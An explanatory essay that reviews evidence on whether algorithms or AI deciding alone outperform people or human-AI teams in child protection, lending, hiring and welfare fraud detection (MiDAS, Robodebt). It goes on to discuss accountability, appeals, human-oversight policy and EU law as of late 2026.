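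With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

Like the Colorado trial, the Northampton trial shows augmentation. But in Colorado the teams improved without investigating more high-scoring children, which suggests they added something of their own. In Northampton, the extra help followed the score, so software could have assigned it the same way. The trial doesn't show whether supervisors improved on the score or would have done better by following it more closely. The drop in later reports may also partly reflect the extra removals, since children in foster care no longer live with the families people had been reporting.

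### What if the AI could read the report?

The Colorado score came from a fairly simple formula that used records of a family's past contact with the authorities. Its designers chose the method partly because it ran quickly. If one child later went into foster care and another did not, the formula gave the first child the higher risk score about 76% of the time.

The algorithm also did not use the content of the new report. The state's computers did not store the text, so the score was the same whether the caller had described a broken arm or a messy kitchen. The team had heard the whole report, so it had information that the algorithm lacked when the two were compared. Grimon and Mills think that leaving some information out of the score may also have helped the workers use it well, because they knew what was missing.

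The algorithm-only rule in their calculation also left out the law's requirements. Colorado requires an investigation of some allegations, such as clear reports of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It forbids an investigation if the report doesn't describe abuse or neglect, however high the score. A newer AI system that could read the report could apply these rules, so the team's advantage over it might be much smaller than its advantage over the score.

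A better system could improve on the teams. Grimon and Mills calculated what would happen if the agency knew the future and investigated the 30% of children who would otherwise suffer most. This would beat the teams with the score if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. About two thirds of the families that workers investigated would not have been in that 30%, close to the share expected from choosing at random. Some may have fallen outside it because the investigation reduced the harm. But no real system could predict harm perfectly, and forecasts of other events in families' lives have been poor.

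Predicting the benefit of a visit is harder still, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without one. An agency would have to compare similar children, ideally after deciding at random which of them to visit. Suppose 10% of children in one kind of family suffer serious harm without a visit, and a visit lowers this to 8%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,400 children, half of them visited, for that kind of family alone. The Colorado county received only 8,309 reports of all kinds during the trial. Several states could pool their records. Few agencies would agree to ignore reports of serious abuse at random, but agencies might agree to randomize borderline cases.

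Workers face the same difficulty. The Colorado results are consistent with teams choosing children whom a visit would help, but the trial did not measure that skill directly. In Allegheny County, workers almost never learned what happened to the families they had investigated or dismissed, so they had little chance to improve. An AI trained on those outcomes could learn from far more cases than any worker sees.

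A new AI could be tested on the Colorado files with the method Grimon and Mills used for the score. But it would need the original reports, not just the notes from the team meetings. The notes contain the workers' judgments about which families were in trouble, so an AI that relied on them would still need the people it was supposed to replace. A fair test would also compare the AI with teams that had its advice, since the teams in these trials had only the old score.

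## What happened where firms and governments took people out of the decision?

Some lenders and welfare agencies have let software decide real cases, and employers have handed parts of hiring over to it. The results range from more profitable car loans to unlawful debts for more than 400,000 Australians. In child protection, people have stayed in charge, so researchers have had to calculate what would have happened if decisions had been based on a score alone.

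### Car loans assigned at random

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced software that could approve a loan and set its terms, work normally done by employees called underwriters. The lender kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to them or to the software. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared how those loans turned out in *Rise of the Machines*.

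The underwriters' loans had a profit rate of 26.4%, and the software's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable. The software's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

Some of the underwriters' losses came from their incentives. The lender had stricter rules for loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and it competed with other lenders for each loan. Underwriters who wanted to win business offered risky borrowers low rates on loans just under that threshold. Among loans just below 125%, the software's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters'. The lender might have avoided some of these losses by changing how it rewarded its staff.

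The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025) reports that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. If underwriters had often learned things like the roofer's hospital contract, they should have done best on complicated applications, where the records reveal least. A lender that kept the easy cases for software and sent the hard ones to people would have been using people where they did worst compared with software.

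The experiment is strong evidence that software can beat people at lending, but it had no group in which underwriters decided with the software's advice. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Costello and colleagues in which people's discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations, which is evidence against AI alone. Random assignment made the applications alike, but the loans may still have differed, because the software charged more and some of its borrowers may have gone elsewhere. None of these figures measures differences in how the software treated racial groups.

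### Black-owned firms and pandemic loans

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied racial disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the American government guaranteed loans to small firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans for a fee, usually 5% for small loans. The size of each loan depended on the firm's payroll, and the government covered every loss, so lenders had no reason to predict who would repay. They received far more applications than they could handle, and their main decision was whom to serve.

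For 4.2 million loans, the researchers used business owners' names and locations to estimate their race. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans from fintech lenders, online companies that process applications almost entirely by software. Black-owned firms' share was 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which relied most on staff.

Black owners may have applied to different lenders, so Howell and colleagues made two better comparisons. First, they compared small banks that automated their processing during the program with similar banks that did not. The share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, at the banks that automated, relative to the others. The increase was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size and the firm's location.

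Second, they used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace assigned to lenders more or less at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan than similar firms with other owners. At fintech lenders, there was no difference.

Automation helped partly because it made small loans worth processing and reached places without a bank branch. Prejudice probably mattered too, since automating a bank raised lending to Black-owned firms most in areas where racist internet searches and other indicators showed more hostility towards Black people.

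These results support the claim about fairness, but the same lenders did badly at keeping out fraud. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) looked for warning signs such as unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, and staff numbers that didn't match those on another government application. At least one sign appeared in 12% of all loans and 23% of fintech loans, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. In testimony to Congress, Griffin (2022) described 938 loans for crop farming in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000.

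Warning signs don't prove fraud, and Griffin runs a firm that investigates it. Still, the signs became more common at fintech lenders as the program went on, so the rush of the first weeks can't explain them. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that fraud accounted for the racial differences they measured. Fintech lenders as a group therefore seem to have been fairer to Black-owned firms but worse at spotting ineligible borrowers.

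Two fintech lenders, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans in the program, so software alone did not make fraud inevitable. Griffin notes that both already had many customers and a reputation to protect. The other fintech lenders could collect a fee on every loan and lose nothing if it was fraudulent, and the program's rules required few checks.

### Equal approval and unequal prices

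Lenders can approve people at equal rates and still charge some of them more. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid higher interest than others who posed the same risk to the lender, costing them more than $450 million a year in total.

Fintech lenders charged minority borrowers about as much extra as other lenders did on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies that buy most American home loans. The gap was smaller at fintech lenders for some federally insured loans. In an earlier version of the study, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

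A likely reason for the unequal prices is that software designed to raise profits will charge more to people who are less likely to compare offers or who have fewer lenders to choose from. It could do this without any data on race. Having an officer check each loan wouldn't help much, because the extra interest is too small to notice without comparing thousands of loans.

Removing people from mortgage approvals might also change less than critics of loan officers expect. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records that included recommendations from automated systems with no access to applicants' race. Those systems approved minority applicants less often because these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the value of their property. These differences also explained most of the racial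 gap in lenders' refusals. They left a gap of only 1 to 2 percentage points, and risks missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of that. So if AI alone had made these decisions with the same information, most of the racial gap would have remained.

A language model may do worse than those race-blind systems if the application reveals race. In 2024, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several commercial models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended different decisions and interest rates for Black and white applicants with otherwise identical applications.

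### Managers who overrule a job test

Few employers let software make the final choice, so most research on hiring concerns software that does part of the work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15% longer, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

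Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager passed over an available applicant for one from a lower group. Suppose three applicants are in the high group, but the manager hires someone from the middle group. The manager may have noticed in the interview that this applicant was unusually keen. If such observations were usually right, managers who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed at least as long. But the researchers found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

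This fits the results for bail judges, most of whom also did worse when they departed from a score. It does not show that every exception was a mistake or that no manager beat the test. The firms didn't randomly assign managers to follow the test. Length of employment is also a proxy that leaves out other things a manager may want, such as politeness to customers.

### AI that interviews and people who decide

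Usually, a person gathers facts from a conversation and an AI analyzes the records. A recruitment company in the Philippines reversed this by letting an AI hold the conversation. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment there with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to make an offer.

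| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Reported discrimination based on gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |
| Change in applicants who started the job | | +18% |
| Change in applicants still employed after a month | | +17% |

The AI covered slightly more of the required topics than human interviewers did and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicted an offer. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, most of the company's recruiters had expected its interviews to be worse. The AI interviews led to more hires without lowering their quality. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be working a month later, and a 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper reports no fall in the productivity of those hired.

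People made every hiring decision in the experiment, although it is sometimes described as AI beating recruiters. It shows that an AI can collect information that people then use well. That weakens one argument for keeping a person in the decision, that only a person can get the facts out of a conversation. But the experiment is a success for people working with AI, and nobody tested what would have happened if the AI had also made the offers.

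About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns against generalizing from one company, one country and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company.

### Who makes the shortlist?

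In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared how an AI and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The AI was a commercial tool that many large companies use. A year later, the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles to see who had found a new job or role.

People whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job, compared with about 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers put both scores into one calculation, the AI's figure stayed near 7 points and the recruiters' fell to about 1. A company that already had the AI's score would have learned very little from the recruiters' scores. The difference between the AI's and the recruiters' figures wasn't quite significant at the usual 5% level for having a new job,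 but it was clearer for having a senior job.

Neither score predicted much. The AI's score explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and other attempts to forecast people's lives have also done poorly. LinkedIn also records whom other employers chose, so if those employers were biased or used similar software, a score that agreed with them would look accurate.

The AI's shortlists included more women and more applicants from racial groups underrepresented in the technology industry, mainly Black and Hispanic people.

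| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top group | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 58% |
| Underrepresented racial groups | 32% | 30% | 42% |

A more diverse shortlist is not necessarily fairer. The recruiters chose women at about 85% of the rate they chose men, while the AI chose men at about half the rate it chose women. The recruiters were fairer if fairness means equal selection rates. But the women who completed an interview may have been stronger candidates than the men, in which case the AI's list could be fair by another measure. Avery and colleagues found no difference in how well the scores predicted results for women and men, or for different racial groups.

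The researchers also found signs of why the recruiters did worse. The recruiters' scores for later questions closely followed their score for the first, and their scoring drifted over the day. The AI's scores for different questions were much less alike, and each added some predictive power.

However, an AI can only judge people who take part. Asking applicants to record answers cut the share who continued by about 53% compared with having no interview at this stage, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 20%. Recorded interviews also put off more of the most qualified applicants than live ones did. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate survey, people considered recorded interviews less fair and expected more competition. An employer that judged its software only by the people who completed an interview would miss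 the applicants who dropped out.

### When the AI is the biased one

A person might still help catch an AI that discriminates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 occupations, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI designed to favor one race to varying degrees.

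Participants in a hiring study showed little racial bias when they chose without AI recommendations, but chose much as the AI did when they received them, according to the University of Washington (2025), where the researchers work. They followed biased advice about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HR Dive reported that even when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice.

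This is good evidence that people may fail to correct unfair AI advice. It isn't evidence that AI alone would be fairer, because people working without AI made the fairest decisions. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because the candidates were equally qualified and no choice was wrong.

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening in which language models ranked applicants by themselves, and changed the names on the résumés. The three models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. They never favored a Black man's name over a white man's. Cutting a résumé down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22%, probably because the models had little else to judge by. That could hurt people applying for a first job.

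Those tests date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. Avery and colleagues point out that studies of résumé-screening software have also had mixed results. The commercial tool they tested favored women, while Wilson and Caliskan's models favored men. An employer can therefore learn little about one system from another's record, and has to test the system it plans to use.

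Testing also has to cover more than overall averages. The recruitment review describes a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that used partly automated matching. Across about 497,000 records, the overall results looked equal, but the audit found differences for particular ages, salaries and combinations of characteristics.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Some of the worst examples of automated decisions come from governments. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS find people guilty of benefit fraud without any employee looking at the case.

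MiDAS compared what people had reported with their employers' records. If an employer had reported wages for a three-month period, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have hidden earnings. MiDAS sent such people multiple-choice questions, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated them as having committed fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The state demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. A federal appeals court described much of this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people the state had accused.

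In 2017 the agency published the results of its own review of 62,784 fraud findings.

| Who found fraud | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

These percentages are shares of accusations, so they don't measure how many frauds the agency missed, but they do suggest that staff helped a great deal. Suppose both rows began with the same kind of cases, in which 15 of every 100 people flagged had committed fraud, and staff kept all 15. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, staff must have kept about 12 of the 85 false accusations and thrown out the other 73.

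The two sets of cases may have differed, though, because people who answered the questions may have been more likely both to have an employee look at their case and to be innocent. Even so, almost any reviewer would improve on software that is wrong 85% of the time. The Michigan case is therefore a strong warning against automating a bad system, but it can't show whether people would improve on a good system.

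Much of the fault lay in the rules. Spreading wages evenly creates false earnings, and silence isn't proof of dishonesty. An employee who had to follow both rules would have accused the same people, but could have phoned them or questioned why so many people seemed to be committing fraud. Even with some staff involvement, the error rate was 44%, so that involvement was far from enough.

### Robodebt

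Australia's welfare department made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It compared the income people had reported every two weeks with the yearly income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, and the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the department divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every two weeks.

For example, suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. The calculation spreads their yearly income of 26,000 dollars evenly, as if they had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the calculation produces a debt of 500 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or 6,500 dollars in total, even though the person owes nothing.

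The scheme, later known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 until late 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the scheme had raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The income-averaging rule was wrong whether a person or a computer applied it. According to the Royal Commission's report, government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would not be lawful. In the scheme's first phase, employees handled the cases, and they also used averages to calculate debts.

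Automation made the damage much greater. A department employee investigating a mismatch could ask the person's employer for payslips, and this work limited how many cases the department could pursue. The online system left the accused person to find the records, which were sometimes years old. It removed the safeguard of an investigation, and having an employee merely sign each debt notice would not have replaced it.

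Better data could have replaced some of the investigation too. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff, so the government no longer has to guess when someone earned the money. With those records, even simple software could get the example right. With only the yearly total, a far more capable AI could not determine when the person had worked, although it could have detected that the total was not enough to tell.

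### Who paid for the mistakes?

MiDAS, Robodebt and the car lender's software, which began deciding loans the year MiDAS started, all used cruder methods than current AI. They differed more in who lost money when the software was wrong and in how people discovered the errors.

| System | Who mainly paid for mistakes | How mistakes came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | The lender | Repayment records, compared with underwriters' loans |
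| Pandemic loans | The government | Outside researchers |
| Mortgage prices | Borrowers | Outside researchers |
| MiDAS | The people accused | Lawsuits and a later review |
| Robodebt | The people accused | Appeals, a court case and a public inquiry |

The car lender lost money on every default, so it had a reason to measure defaults and correct its software. Michigan collected penalties from people it wrongly accused, and the costs to the state came much later, including a $20 million settlement in 2022. Australia's government expected Robodebt to save money, and every false debt that someone paid looked like a saving.

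Making the operator pay for losses from its decisions is not enough to make those decisions fair. A mortgage lender that overcharges Black borrowers makes more money, so the problem won't appear as a loss in its accounts. Making the operator pay is also not always necessary for accuracy. Square and Intuit kept suspicious loans rare even though the government would have covered the losses, which may have been partly because they had reputations to protect.

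Quick feedback seems to matter less than having a reliable outcome to measure. Some of the car lender's results took three years to appear, but they were informative because the lender had assigned applications at random and could see whether borrowers repaid. The welfare agencies had no comparable record of outcomes and treated an unpaid or unanswered notice as a sign of guilt, so their mistakes could look like successful detection.

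Appeals work only if they lead the agency to correct the rule as well as the individual case. From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averages did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people who had appealed but kept using averages for others. Many people never appealed, and in Michigan some did not know they had been accused until the state took their money.

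This comparison rests on a handful of cases, and public inquiries investigate disasters more often than systems that work. But at least one remedy would have taken little work. If Michigan had asked investigators to check 50 randomly chosen fraud findings in the first month, they would probably have found that about 42 were wrong. The agency could then have stopped the software without having employees review every case.

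## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

In Michigan and Australia, governments automated bad rules, and better rules or records would have prevented most of the harm. Other objections to letting AI decide alone would remain even if it made fewer mistakes than any human-AI team and treated groups more fairly. They concern who is to blame for a mistake, what a refused applicant is owed, and who makes the moral choices built into the system.

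### Blame when nobody was careless

Suppose the roofer's bank lets software decide alone, and the software refuses a loan that the roofer would have repaid. The roofer's business fails. The programmers did careful work, the bank tested the software thoroughly, and no officer opened the file. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that it can be unfair to blame anyone when a machine that learns causes harm like this.

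The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes its behavior in a manual and hands control to the operator. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning fits neither case, because it changes its own rules as it works and nobody can predict exactly what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

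Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Robert Sparrow is the other main defender of this view, according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. Greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection. If a team wrongs 120 people a year and AI alone wrongs 80, those 80 still have nobody to hold responsible.

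One reply is that the law can make a company pay for harm even when nobody was at fault. It can also stop companies from passing that cost to someone else. A Colorado law signed in May 2026 voids contract clauses that would protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Liability gives a bank a reason to reduce its mistakes, but it doesn't provide everything people want from responsibility. For Matthias, a responsible person can explain what they intended and believed, or is someone others can fairly resent or blame, and compensation from the bank provides neither that explanation nor a person to blame.

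A better reply is that someone often does have enough control. Matthias's elevator learns while it works, but a bank can stop its software from learning before using it on real cases. The bank can then measure how often the software refuses good applicants. If a manager sees that the rate is 8% and approves the software anyway, the manager is responsible for accepting that rate, even without knowing which applicants will be wrongly refused. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky elevator without a proper warning.

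That still leaves mistakes nobody could have foreseen, but people make those too. A careful doctor can miss a rare disease without deserving blame. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

The gap is therefore real, but smaller than it first appears. It matters most where holding someone to account is part of the purpose, as when a court sends a person to prison. For loans or diagnoses, an institution that kept the less accurate team just to have someone to blame would let 40 more people suffer a mistake each year.

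### A reason and someone to appeal to

A refused applicant may also want a reason and a chance to reply. If the refusal was wrong, as can happen even with a system that is right 99% of the time, an appeal may be the only way to find out. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when an employee took the trouble to look into it.

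*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more generally that a rule may work for most people but not fit a particular person. It says anyone using such a rule should consider how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm a mistake would do. But this doesn't always require a person to decide. Software could meet part of this requirement by requesting more information whenever a case is uncertain and a mistake would be serious.

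Huq, a law professor, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Huq considers four possible justifications and finds that none supports such a right in general: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and harm to others. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up the position as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may in time demand decisions by AI.

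Insisting that people decide can lead to worse decisions. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under community pressure and let people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often.

Appeals can also add mistakes. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing their children's deserved low grades and persuading fallible reviewers to raise them. Suppose the bank, similarly, refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, and officers approve 40. But 300 of the other 900 appeal too, and officers approve 60 who will default. That leaves 60 wrongful refusals and adds 60 wrongful approvals, so mistakes rise from 100 to 120. If richer applicants appeal more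 often, the process also favors them.

Huq therefore wants reviews to examine how well the whole system performs and how to improve it. Robodebt supports this, since successful appeals canceled individual debts while the unlawful rule stayed in use. But Huq's right would not necessarily have helped Taylor, because it is a claim to a good instrument more than to a correct decision, and a good instrument can still produce a wrong decision about someone.

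Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to challenge a decision, in addition to regulation of the whole system. That seems the better approach, and a person doesn't always need to decide the challenge. Taylor needed someone to correct her record, and then software could have decided again. The roofer could upload the hospital contract and get a new decision from the software. A person is harder to replace when the applicant accepts the facts but argues that the rule is unjust.

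Both people and AI can give explanations that sound convincing but don't describe how they reached the decision. Software has one advantage, which is that you can rerun a case with one fact changed. This can reveal bias, and it can also provide a reason for the decision. For example, the bank could tell the roofer that three years of accounts instead of one would have led to approval.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to defending machines by pointing to human flaws. They argue that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Some of these affect which decision is right, so they count towards accuracy. For example, a violinist may refuse a drug because it causes tremors. Other considerations concern how it feels to be judged by a machine. Better results don't remove that drawback, so an institution would have to weigh it against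 the mistakes that AI would prevent.

### Who chose the 10% limit?

Even when AI decides alone, someone at the roofer's bank has set the 10% limit, and someone has to choose between measures of fairness that can't all be satisfied. Matthias mentions software that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. That may be the right choice, but they made it in advance for every patient, whereas a doctor could have asked each patient which mistake they feared more.

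Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a conflict that officials such as judges and social workers face every day. They have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. No balance between the two is objectively correct. Automating these decisions usually gives the rules priority over individual circumstances.

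Moving these choices to the design stage can make them more open. Loan officers also apply limits, some generous and some strict, but rarely write them down. If a public lender published its 10% limit, local firms could argue for 15%, and a newspaper could report how many people each limit would exclude.

In practice, the choices may become harder to see. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which voids those contract clauses, requires a company to give anyone it refuses a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. The person can also ask for the software's name and the kinds of personal data it used. But the act does not specifically require the company to reveal its cut-off or how it weighed one kind of mistake against another, and the company may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so. The roofer could learn which software the bank used without learning that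 the limit was 10%.

Keeping a person in the decision doesn't necessarily leave the moral choices to that person. Green cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. People can be influenced this way without realizing it. Designers who show a judge the risk of a new arrest, but not what jail would do to the defendant's family, may therefore influence the judge's priorities without stating their own.

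Green would require institutions to defend these choices publicly. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the explanation through a democratic process. The choices would then be more open than when each official decides privately, whether AI alone or a team of people and AI handled the cases. Without such a requirement, automation could hide these choices from everyone but the designers.

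### When human review is only a label

Many governments answer these objections by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

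Green argues that people usually can't provide the protection that these policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier for governments to adopt bad tools. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

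The Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* shows the same problem in court. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can't improve any decisions if it may only support those that judges would have made anyway.

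Green says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is a strong argument against using human review to excuse a bad system, but its implications for a good one are less clear. If people can't correct an AI that is better than they are, that counts in favor of letting it decide alone, but Green rejects simply leaving governments to depend on algorithms. The evidence that people can't correct AI is also mixed, as Green acknowledges when discussing Allegheny County's child protection workers.

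Human review can also put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. But operators who take the blame protect the technology and the organization behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their override made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error, but managers had also ignored problems with a clogged filter.

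Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge Uber.

These cases weaken the argument that a team closes the responsibility gap. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and approves a wrong recommendation has too little control, by Matthias's test, to deserve much of the blame. But the bank could fairly hold an officer responsible if that officer had enough time, the full file and real authority to disagree. Elish's examples also involve people controlling machines in an emergency, while most loan decisions can wait.

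*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" mainly because companies can use it to suggest that a person controls decisions when that person is only told about them. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. A loan decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. The paper calls this misleading use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

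They also see a legal incentive for humanwashing. Some European rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may be able to avoid them by adding a person who changes nothing. An applicant refused by AI and such a person could have fewer rights than one refused by AI alone. The Schufa ruling has made avoiding these rights harder, because how strongly the person relies on the system now matters. The paper offers arguments, not new data, so it doesn't show how common humanwashing is. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

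### What the law required in late 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

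Article 22 has no exception for AI that makes better decisions. The roofer's bank could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but the argument is weaker if its officers could decide instead. The European Commission has proposed an amendment that, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, would let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the general ban, with limited exceptions. The proposal is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed their position on the wider package of changes in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to agree its own.

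Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI, which includes being able to interpret, override and reverse its output, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They don't have to take part in every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a supervisor who has the power to intervene may provide better oversight than an employee who signs every case without thinking.

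Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

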